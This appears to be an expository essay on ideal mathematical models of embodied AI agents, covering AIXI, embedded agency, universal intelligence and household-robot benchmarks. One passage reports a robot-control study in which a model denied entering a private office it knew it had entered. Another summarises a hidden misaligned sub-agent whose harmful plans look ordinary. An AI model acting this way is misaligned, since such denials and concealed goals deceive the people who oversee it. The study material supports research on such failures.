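# Ideal models of embodied agents that could do any task a person can do

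## Agents, bodies, worlds and tasks

An ideal model of an embodied agent describes mathematically the best possible behaviour of a system that senses and acts through a physical body, given stated assumptions about its world and resources. The mathematics comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from numerical rewards, and from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Marcus Hutter combined the two in 2000 in AIXI, an ideal agent that learns about its world by weighing every program that might be running that world. Much later theory deals with the fact that a robot, unlike AIXI, must do its computing inside the world it acts in.

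Suppose a person asks a robot to make tea in a kitchen the robot has never entered. The robot has a computer in its chest, a battery, cameras and two hands. It has no map of the cupboards, and the kettle might not work. Most adults could do this easily, so a model of an agent that could do any task a person can do has to cover this task.

### The loop of action and percept

*Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, defines an agent broadly as something that acts in an environment, so a dog, a lamp and a corporation are all agents. The ideal models need a narrower definition, in which an agent is a system that receives percepts and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.

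Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the usual loop, using a robot as the example. At time step $t$ the agent sends out an action $a_t$. The environment, meaning whatever receives the action, returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, an observation and a number called the reward. Then step $t+1$ begins. For the tea robot, an action is a batch of commands to the motors in its wheels, arms and fingers, and an observation is a set of camera frames and sensor readings. The reward might come from a person who presses a button when the tea arrives, or from a software module that checks for a full cup. Leike points out that dividing time into steps suits a robot, even in a kitchen that changes continuously, because its electronics run at discrete frequencies.

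Poole and Mackworth stress that the agent controls only the commands to its motors, and that motors can be slow, noisy or broken. The agent may send the command "close the fingers" and still leave the cup on the counter. So in this loop the robot's arm is part of the environment, along with the kettle.

The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every possible history, an action or a probability for each action. An environment $\mu$ gives, for every history and next action, a probability for each percept. Both depend on the whole history because the latest camera frame can leave out something the agent needs. After a cupboard door closes, for example, only earlier frames show where the cups are. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant. Leike drops this assumption, along with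 the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake. Unlike an agent that loses a video game, a robot that smashes the only teapot can't start again. These definitions of history, policy and environment are still in use, for instance in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026).

### Reward, utility and the horizon

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and a plain sum will not do as a measure of that. A policy that earns 1 at every step forever and a policy that earns ½ at every step forever both have an infinite total, so the sum cannot rank them. The standard repair is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. In the commonest version each step of delay multiplies a reward by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, counted from step $t$, is then

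$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that chance in the policy and the environment might bring. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 when the rewards themselves lie in that range. An optimal policy is one with the highest value after every history.

The discount constant $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the agent plans. The horizon is the stretch of future that counts, and some models end it at a fixed step. Discounting has no such cutoff, so theorists use an effective horizon, the number of steps that carries all but a small fraction of the total weight. Suppose the tea robot acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.99$. Ninety-nine percent of the weight then falls within 459 steps, or about 46 seconds. If the kettle takes three minutes to boil, a reward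 at that moment counts for roughly a seventy-millionth of the same reward now. If the robot also gets even a tiny reward for saving battery charge, the optimal policy may be to stand still. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 extends the effective horizon to about 77 minutes, which is enough for making tea and washing up. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, includes experiments on how the discount affects how far ahead they plan.

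A goal can also be written as a utility function. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the agent a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history, and treats reward as the special case in which the utility comes directly from a number in the percept. The distinction matters for a robot because a reward arrives through a physical channel that somebody has to build, while a utility function is part of the agent's specification and can score the whole record of what happened in the kitchen.

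### Embodied, embedded, and intelligent because of a body

A model of a robot can include any one of these three claims without the others: that the robot has a body, that it is part of its world, and that it became intelligent by having a body. People often confuse the three.

In the sense that fits the tea robot, an agent is embodied if it senses and acts through a physical body. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, report that there is no consensus on the term and settle on "the purposeful exchange of energy and information with a physical environment". They allow a simulated environment to count if it enforces physical constraints. The mention of energy is useful because a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings can break things and run out of power.

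An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can store, run and alter it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, he can hold every possible version of it in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

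The loop of action and percept describes Alexei. Researchers call such a model dualistic because the agent computes outside the world and interacts with it only through fixed channels. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states the exact assumption that nothing that happens in the environment overwrites the agent's policy. This is accurate enough for a chess program but false for the tea robot, because steam that reaches the computer in its chest can change the rule that picks its next action, and the change does not arrive as a percept. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) allows for this in an alternative model, where the environment has a hidden state containing facts about the agent that the agent cannot access, such as a cracked solder joint. *Ethical Artificial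 Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) adds the practical points that real agents depend on their environment for resources and that it can spy on, manipulate and damage them.

A model can give an agent a body and still leave the agent outside the world. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO with AIXI for a brain. It receives camera images and microphone signals, sends commands to the limbs and loudspeaker, and gets a reward that depends partly on the battery level and the condition of the body parts. The model represents the whole body as data, but its formula for choosing actions still treats the agent's computation as undisturbed, whatever happens to the battery. Conversely, a trading program on a server has no limbs but is still part of the world, since an operator can copy it, edit it or shut it down.

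Whether intelligence comes from having a body is a separate debate. *Embodied Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a family of views: that bodies limit which concepts a creature can acquire, that other explanations should replace computational ones, or that the body is part of the thinking system. (Writers in that tradition also use "embedded" in a different sense from ours, to mean that a well-arranged environment reduces mental work.) *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) rejects the claim that intelligence needs a body. Whichever side is right, the robot's surroundings can still physically affect it, for example when steam gets into its chest.

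### Programs, description length and answers that settle

The robot does not know which kitchen it is in, so an ideal agent must reason about a set of possible kitchens. The usual approach treats each possible world as a program that takes actions as input and outputs percepts. This requires defining what programs can do and how to measure their length.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows one fixed set of rules and never runs out of memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program, because it can simulate every other Turing machine given its description. Something is computable if some program can produce it on an ordinary computer with enough time and memory. Leike argues that restricting the possible worlds to computable ones probably excludes nothing real, because current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a physical system of finite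 size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. Hutter, in *Algorithmic complexity*, compares sixteen repetitions of "01" with a patternless string of the same length. The contrast is clearer with a million digits. A one-line program can print "01" 500,000 times, but a million digits from coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a million can have a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

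Program length depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed number of bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, note that Fortran, Java or LISP would all work, since a translator from one to another adds the same number of bits whatever the string. This constant hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but it can make up most of the program length for a very short one.

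No program computes $K$. Trying every program, shortest first, until one prints $x$ fails because some programs run forever and no general test can tell which, as Levin (2020) explains in *Fundamentals of Computing*. But one can run all the programs in parallel, a little at a time, and record the length of the shortest one so far that has printed $x$ and halted. This length never rises, and it eventually reaches $K(x)$. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) describes this as approximation from above. However, one can never rule out that a shorter program, still running, will eventually print $x$ and halt.

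Quantities that a program can approach in this way are called limit-computable. The program's answers eventually settle, but nothing indicates when they have. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) propose limit-computability as a minimum standard for any ideal of a perfect agent, because an ideal that no ordinary computer can even approach would be useless as a guide to practical research. The standard is weak. A tea robot could meet it and still be useless to a guest, because its choice of cupboard might settle only at some unknown future date. Even so, they prove that AIXI as first defined fails the standard, while a modified version that accepts slightly less than the best possible reward meets it.

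### What an ideal model is for

An ideal model describes the best possible behaviour under its assumptions and does not have to be buildable. Leike therefore sets aside all limits on computing, while conceding that this is unrealistic. Removing those limits makes it easier to see which difficulties have other causes. With unlimited computing, chess becomes trivial because the agent can work through the entire tree of moves. Making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen is still hard, because the robot has to find out which kitchen it is in, and opening each cupboard takes time and risks breaking something.

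Researchers disagree about how much authority the result should have. Hutter calls AIXI a "gold standard" that practical programs should aim for, though he grants that it is more a definition than an algorithm. Leike treats it as a description of what a strong AI does, without the details of learning and computing, and not as a recipe for building one. In support, Leike notes in the thesis that systems based on neural networks easily beat the programs that researchers had built by approximating AIXI. Leike's reading seems safer.

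The main risk of an idealisation is assuming away the problem one wants to study. Assuming unlimited computing is harmless when studying what a robot can infer from a half-open cupboard about where the cups are, but it removes the problem of how long the robot should think while a pan boils over.

### The choices a modeller has to make

Anyone modelling the tea robot has to answer the following questions, roughly in this order, because the early answers limit the later ones.

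1. Whether the model needs a body at all, or only some channel for acting.
2. Which tasks count as "any task a person can do", and what separates success from failure on each.
3. What rule picks the action while the boundary between agent and world stays fixed.
4. Which parts of that rule fail once the agent has a body that can come to harm, and hands that can reach its own hardware.
5. How to describe a world that stores the agent's memory and runs its program.
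6. What the agent should expect of its own later choices, and of other agents that reason as it does.
7. How much computing time and memory each decision may use.
8. What the agent may spend in energy and materials, and how fast the world moves while it thinks. The kettle boils on its own schedule.

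## Deciding whether an autonomous AI must be modelled with a body

People give two reasons for including a body in a model of an autonomous AI. The first is that a system cannot become intelligent without handling things. The second is that the AI's processor, memory and power supply are part of the world it acts on, so a model that omits them also omits ways the world can change what the agent does. The second reason does not depend on the first, and the evidence up to December 2026 seems to favour accepting only the second.

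### The case for learning through a body

The developmental argument usually starts from what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. A system that has only ever processed text can relate the word "kettle" to "boil", "spout" and "tea", and those to further words, but none of these relations connects a word to an actual kettle. A person can make that connection by picking one up. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) makes the point with a banana. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people across a broad range of tasks.) It argues that any explanation of why a banana of a certain shade is fit to eat ultimately rests on other people having eaten such bananas without trouble.

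In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) emphasise acting. They object that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a fixed collection of text curated by other people, so they never have to find anything out for themselves. Their main experimental evidence is Held and Hein's 1963 study of kittens on a carousel. One kitten could move the carousel by its own actions, while another could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten developed normal vision.

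Both kittens in Held and Hein's experiment had bodies, but only one controlled its movement. The result therefore supports learning by acting, and a program that edits a file and checks what breaks is also acting. Paolo and colleagues more or less accept this. They define embodiment broadly, to cover anything that perceives its environment, interacts with it, and learns from it, so saying that AI needs embodiment in their sense doesn't mean that it needs a robot. One example they give is a network router that adapts to traffic. They also place social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, because the recommendation systems learn almost entirely from their interactions with users.

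In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which grew out of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. They argue this because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent are animals, including humans, and because complex behaviour forms a continuum from octopuses and dolphins to people. But their definition of an embodied system includes simulated systems that have sensors, actuators and a constant exchange with their surroundings, so a simulated robot in a simulated kitchen would qualify.

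The appeal to animals is also a weak argument that intelligence requires a body. It shows only that intelligence can arise in things with bodies. All the agreed examples of intelligence are also made of living cells and descend from a common ancestor, yet few people conclude that intelligence requires either.

In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) attack the developmental argument. They think living bodies matter because an organism must continually build and repair itself or die, which robots don't have to do. A phone can warn its owner that its battery is low, but if the battery runs out, the owner can recharge it and the phone will work as before. Most robots are like the phone in this respect. Engineers also decided in advance what these robots can sense and do, and moving around changes neither. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that can't move might, under the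 right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. They think having a body only makes learning cause and effect more efficient, because a program without one could learn the same relations from enough recorded observations.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan define embodiment more narrowly, as spatial presence in the physical world, so their disagreement with the other side is real. They collect five established definitions of intelligence, extract four properties that together would satisfy all five, and ask whether each property needs a body.

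To be motivated, an agent must rank some situations above others, and it can't get that ranking from manipulating symbols alone. The ranking has to come from something outside the symbols, so the agent needs what Ma and Narayanan call grounding, which means consistent links between symbols and an external reality. A digital environment can provide this. Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that real motivation comes from the struggle to stay alive. They argue that survival is simply a long, hard goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently hard goal in a sufficiently rich digital environment would work as well.

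They argue that prediction, unlike the other three, does not even need grounding. Language models learned to predict text extremely well from the statistics of text alone.

An agent needs grounding to understand causes, because it has to try things and see what follows. The environment must respond by consistent rules, but they need not be the laws of physics. Learning from experience combines a way to value outcomes with a way to move towards better ones. Ma and Narayanan can cite decades of reinforcement learning in which programs improved by trial and error inside games.

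The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on its list of four properties. Anyone who thinks that intelligence includes knowing how hard to grip a wet cup will want to add a fifth. Ma and Narayanan answer that intelligence in general doesn't require physical intuition, and that a program could in theory learn it from images and sound. But they concede that learning it this way would be extremely inefficient and that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way" to acquire it, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. They are therefore defending only the claim that intelligence without a body is possible, which is compatible with bodies being very useful.

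A model must still include a body when the tasks are physical. Tan and Jaiswal argue that a machine that can do anything people do must act in the physical world, and call this the clearest argument for embodiment and perhaps the least interesting. They add that the body affects even abstract planning, since a route across a building is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor strong enough for the particular machine. The tea robot needs arms because making tea is a physical task, however its intelligence developed.

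### Hardware inside the world

The argument from hardware is about what a model of an already capable machine has to contain, not how intelligence arises.

Demski and Garrabrant build it on the contrast between Alexei, the video-game player, and Emmy, who lives inside her world. What makes Alexei easy to model is that his game is a function from button presses to pictures. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he can work out what each sequence of presses would produce, and then choose the best one. In symbols, he has a function $f$ from actions to results and picks

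$$a^* = \arg\max_a f(a),$$

the action $a$ with the highest score. Emmy has no such function. She has a world, and the world contains her, including the process by which she chooses. In their phrase, "Emmy is the universe poking itself."

Even the list of Emmy's inputs can change. Beaulieu and Kriegman describe a physical example from the cybernetician Gordon Pask, who grew metal circuits in a solution by passing current through it. He supplied more energy to the circuits that responded to sound. They became sensitive to sound although nobody had designed a microphone, so a model that listed their inputs at the start would have omitted it.

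Demski and Garrabrant derive four areas of open problems from the contrast between the two characters, and they regard all four as aspects of a single problem.

The problem in **decision theory** is how to compare actions when the choice is itself a fact about the world. Suppose the tea robot can read its own program and works out that it will open the left cupboard. To compare the two cupboards, it also needs to work out what would have happened had it opened the right one. The usual method conditions on the event "I open the right cupboard", but the robot has given that event probability zero, so the calculation divides by zero. If a second robot with the same program and memories is in the kitchen next door, it is also unclear whether the first robot should reason as though it were choosing for both.

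**Embedded world-models** concern how an agent can represent a world much larger than itself. Standard Bayesian learning starts from a list of complete possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one complete world, so her list does not include the true one, and theorems that assume it does don't apply to her. She must also cope with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about consequences of her knowledge that she has not had time to work out. And she needs to move between levels of description, since a cup is one object when the robot reaches for it and a set of pieces when it falls. In a worse case, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis, the agent finds that its goal uses concepts that are missing from its improved picture of the world.

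**Robust delegation** is the problem of handing a goal to a more capable successor, which may be a later version of the same agent. The tea robot, for example, might install an update overnight. The old version decides what to install, but the new one may be far more capable and will be the one acting in the morning. The old version therefore needs grounds for trusting reasoning it cannot reproduce, and the new one needs a way to learn what its less capable predecessor wanted. The people responsible for both would also like the successor to be corrigible, meaning that it permits further corrections even when they would interfere with its current goal.

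**Subsystem alignment** deals with conflict inside an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent to raise money. The sub-agent proposes plans that look like ordinary ways of making money but would wreck the world. Such a conflict can also arise by accident, because a search through a rich enough set of possible programs may return one that pursues a goal slightly different from the goal of the search.

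Demski and Garrabrant call their work an informal survey, and its evidence is puzzles and small logical examples. It shows that the standard theory gives no definite account of agents like Emmy. It doesn't show how often a real machine would have problems for these reasons, which later proofs and simulations of AIXI in a body begin to address.

### Why a program on a server is in the same position

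None of the four problem areas involves arms or wheels, so all four apply equally to a program on a server, such as the trading program that an operator can edit or shut down.

Ma and Narayanan dismiss the objection that computers have bodies too, arguing that the same program gives the same result on any hardware, so the physical form belongs to the implementation and not to the computation. This is correct about a program as written, and it is enough for their question about intelligence. It is not enough for modelling an autonomous system, because it holds only if the hardware keeps running the same program.

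The gap appears in Ma and Narayanan's own example, a language model on a server that reads, writes and edits files as a form of memory, creates and runs code, and sells small pieces of software to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. Unless someone adds a barrier, the files it can edit could include those that hold its own program, and a careless clean-up command might erase the record of what it was supposed to be doing. In a footnote, they also assume that energy and computing power are so abundant that running the model costs practically nothing. A real agent with the same job would have to pay for electricity and processors out of its earnings.

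In one respect, the server agent matches Emmy more closely than the robot does. A program can be copied with one command instead of being built in a factory, so the puzzle about identical agents choosing at the same moment would arise far more often among programs than among robots. Delegation is also easier, since an agent that writes code can write its own replacement.

The server agent therefore needs an embedded model, though it has no body in the everyday sense.

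### What systems without bodies have achieved

If the developmental argument is right, tests should show that systems without bodies reach a limit, most clearly in physical tasks.

Many older results were already evidence against a general limit. Ma and Narayanan list programs that surpassed people at chess and Go, predicted protein structures accurately and discovered mathematical algorithms. These are all well-defined problems that did not require a program to act in unpredictable physical surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects results that come much closer to physical work. Within one year, Anthropic's Claude planned a route for a rover on Mars, and OpenAI's Astra beat the best dedicated robot models at manipulating objects. The dedicated models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions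 directly into robot commands. Claude and Astra are general-purpose models that take in text and images and were not built specifically for robots.

Astra, a general model with no body of its own, controlled a robot better than models designed for the purpose, which is hard to square with a strong version of the developmental claim. A defender can reply that Astra learned from text and pictures produced by people with bodies, so its grounding came from them, much as Tan and Jaiswal's banana-eater relies on earlier banana-eaters. That seems right. The results don't settle whether intelligence could have arisen in a universe without bodies, but a modeller only has to know whether the particular system needs its own body to become capable, and apparently it does not.

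Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found a serious weakness when they put the five latest generally available Claude models through six everyday scenarios, once as written hypotheticals and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. These results show that a model can respond well to a situation described in writing and still handle it badly when controlling a robot. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the numbers are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in a home.

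Tan and Jaiswal predicted in 2023 that most discerning researchers would not accept that a system had general intelligence until it had successfully operated a robot in uncontrolled, real surroundings over a long period. Their prediction is about how general intelligence would be proven, so it holds even if the claim about how it develops is wrong.

### What robots have achieved in unfamiliar homes

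General-purpose robots have improved quickly, but the success rates mean little without the conditions behind them.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) introduced a single robot model that can follow instructions for tasks absent from its training data. The company reports the "first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model recombines skills from different tasks, for example to use a new kitchen appliance. The model also transferred a skill learned with one body to another. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a two-armed industrial robot running the model folded T-shirts with 80 percent success, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot.

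In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can…*, one of the researchers recalls that an early experiment with an air fryer had a success rate of 5 percent. After about half an hour spent improving the wording of the instructions, the rate rose to 95 percent with the same robot and fryer. A success rate for such a system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the instructions and how many attempts that person had.

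A larger test in real homes followed in September 2026. Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the humanoid robot company Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, which had not been trained in those homes. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (腾讯科技) sets out the rules. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A partly finished chore scored nothing, and a robot failed the whole trial if a person had to intervene even once for safety. Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for those chores.

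爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. The number comes from the company that sells the robot, but the scoring was strict. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but they had already learned the three chores elsewhere, from data specific to each one. They were like a tea robot that knows how to make tea and lacks only the layout of the kitchen, although none of the three chores involved boiling water. They are still some way from being able to take on any chore a person might name.

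In Figure's test, the model trained first on Figure's large collection of human behaviour succeeded 56 percent of the time. A model with the same design and chore-specific data, but without that prior training, succeeded 9 percent of the time, so the recordings of people going about their tasks accounted for the difference. Like the passive kitten, the model had no control over what it saw in those recordings, yet it learned a great deal from them. The chore-specific training still mattered, so the result does not show that watching is enough, but it is evidence against the view that an agent has to acquire its skills mainly by acting through its own body.

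Speed is a separate weakness. Folding four towels took more than five minutes in Figure's demonstration, according to *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) from 智东西, another Chinese technology outlet. The same report describes a robot that missed its grip on the last object in a room, changed its angle and tried again. In June, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) described a robot in Wuhan that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. The robot was working in a model apartment, and the article gives no success rate.

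The tests closer to making tea are in simulation. RoboCasa365 is a benchmark of household tasks in simulated kitchens, with 50 tasks in its standard evaluation. In July, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reported an average success rate of 57.4 percent, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. In September, *ZimaBlue* (2026) reported results for each task, based on 50 attempts. Its model switched on an electric kettle 90 percent of the time, completed the longer task of boiling a kettle 50 percent of the time, and prepared coffee 22 percent of the time. The method in *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) scored 0 out of 30 on a task named ArrangeTea, but it scored only 23.6 percent over the whole benchmark, so its zero is weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

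The drop in success rate from single actions to whole tasks is roughly what we would expect if errors accumulate. The *ZimaBlue* model averaged 78.1 percent on single skills such as opening a drawer. If a task required six such skills in a row and failures were independent, the robot would complete it about 23 percent of the time ($0.781^6 \approx 0.23$). This is only a rough guide, because real failures are not independent and a robot can retry, but it suggests why a robot that does each step of tea-making fairly well would still often fail to make the tea.

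These results bear less directly on the argument from hardware, because the test conditions mostly keep the hardware from changing. Figure used one frozen version of its model for each chore, and its staff stood ready to intervene. This is sensible, but it comes close to enforcing the assumption that nothing in the environment alters the agent's policy. The resulting success rates do not measure how often a robot left alone for a year would damage or change its own machinery. Even a 100 percent success rate would not remove the need for an embedded model, because the robot's computer would still be in the kitchen, where events could alter it.

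### Three questions for a particular system

Taken literally, the argument from hardware applies to everything that computes, including a pocket calculator. But modellers can safely leave out facts that make no difference to the answer. Three questions help to decide whether the hardware makes a difference. Can the system's actions affect its own hardware, including its memory and program files? Does its task need physical effects? Does the time it spends thinking change the result?

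| System | Actions reach its own hardware? | Needs physical effects? | Thinking time matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | No, if isolated | No | Only with a deadline |
| Agent that administers its own server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tea-making robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The theorem prover receives a mathematical statement and returns a proof, which a separate program checks. If it runs in an isolated process, nothing it writes can alter the machine, and a proof is equally valid whether it takes a minute or a week, so Alexei's model suits it well. But this depends on the set-up, not the subject matter. If the same prover is allowed to run arbitrary commands so that it can look up lemmas, its actions may affect its own files.

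The power might still fail while the prover works. A model with a fixed boundary can account for this by discounting future rewards more heavily, but only if the agent's actions don't affect the chance of failure. Suppose that at each step the machine has a probability $q$ of stopping for good, after which it earns nothing. A reward $k$ steps ahead then arrives only with probability $(1-q)^k$, so its weight falls from $\gamma^k$ to $(\gamma(1-q))^k$. This has the same effect as a smaller discount constant, so the model needs no description of the power supply. With ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.9999$ and $q = 0.0001$, the effective horizon shrinks from about 77 minutes to about 38.

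An agent that administers its own server can end or alter itself through an ordinary mistake, because its job consists of installing updates, deleting files and restarting the machine it runs on. Its thinking time also matters because the server keeps running while it thinks, so a nearly full disk may fill up while the agent considers which logs to delete. A model of this task therefore needs a clock and an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the environment it acts on. The model can leave out arms and cameras because it can describe everything in the task as states of files and processes.

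The tea robot requires the full description because it has to move real objects, the water boils whether or not it has finished planning, and it can pour that water over its own battery. But a modeller does not need the full description for every question about the robot. Alexei's model is good enough for choosing which cupboard to open first, which depends on beliefs about where people keep cups. If the robot must decide whether to lean over the steaming kettle to reach the cupboard, the model has to include the computer in its chest.

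## Stating what it means to solve any task a person can solve

"Any task a person can do" has at least two readings. It could mean any task that some person somewhere can do, including heart surgery, piano tuning and making tea. Or it could mean any task that one ordinary adult can do, which includes making tea but not heart surgery. Neither reading specifies how well the machine must do each task, how long it may take, or whether the standard is relaxed if it has a gripper instead of fingers. Theorists have proposed several exact definitions to replace the phrase, and the same tea-making robot can meet one but not another.

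### Averaging over all computable tasks

The broadest substitute does not mention people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they take the range to be every environment that a program can simulate. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

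$\mu$ is one environment, including its rule for giving rewards, so a kitchen where making tea is rewarded and an identical kitchen where making coffee is rewarded are different environments. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$. The limit of 1 keeps the total reward finite, which is usually done by discounting. Legg and Hutter did not want to pick a discount constant, because for every horizon some task needs a longer one.

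$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights don't have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. The weight depends on the environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, an intricate wallpaper pattern in a kitchen increases $K(\mu)$ but doesn't make it harder to make tea there.

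A toy case with three environments shows how the sum behaves.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.197** |

The specialist wins, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. The generalist would have to earn more than 0.76 in every environment to overtake it. If the specialist had succeeded only in environment C, it would have scored only about 0.016. Legg and Hutter discuss a specialist of that kind, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. It scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it.

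A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent can do every task a person can do, because the score is a sum, and success at one task can make up for failure at another. Human tasks may also add almost nothing to the score. If the shortest program for a realistic kitchen with a reward for making tea is 1,000 bits long, an agent that always fails to make tea loses at most $2^{-1000}$ of a point, which is less than $10^{-300}$.

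A modeller can fix some of this by shrinking $E$. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that the formula also works on a smaller set, such as the tasks at which humans excel. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, suggest keeping tasks of current and future human interest and either excluding the rest or giving them less weight. They warn that outright exclusion would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees for AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the full set. Exclusion also requires someone to specify which tasks to keep.

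The score also cannot provide a threshold for "human-level". Legg and Hutter do not know what a person would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score almost as well. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because $K$ is uncomputable, and the score depends somewhat on the choice of universal Turing machine.

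Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing time out of their measure of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about intelligence, but Schaul and colleagues object that two agents that choose the same actions then get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act. An agent making tea for a guest has to finish in a reasonable time.

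### Matching the median person

Most current definitions of AGI compare the machine with people directly. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term for a system at "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks" and exclude predictions about general robotics from their scope. Their standard comes from Levels of AGI, Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the scheme's "Competent" level starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and physical abilities increase a system's generality but aren't required for it. In the scheme's own table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks.

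It matters a good deal whose median this is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. The choice hardly matters for making tea, but it decides the result for plumbing. The median plumber can solder a pipe and the median school-leaver cannot, so a robot that can't do any plumbing could match the school-leaver.

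Burnell and colleagues would take this measurement by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and testing each with private tasks that the system has not seen before. People would do the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. The result is a profile that gives the system's percentile on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten beats half the sample on every faculty, but not the same half each time. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but such a profile would still be less ordinary than the word "median" suggests.

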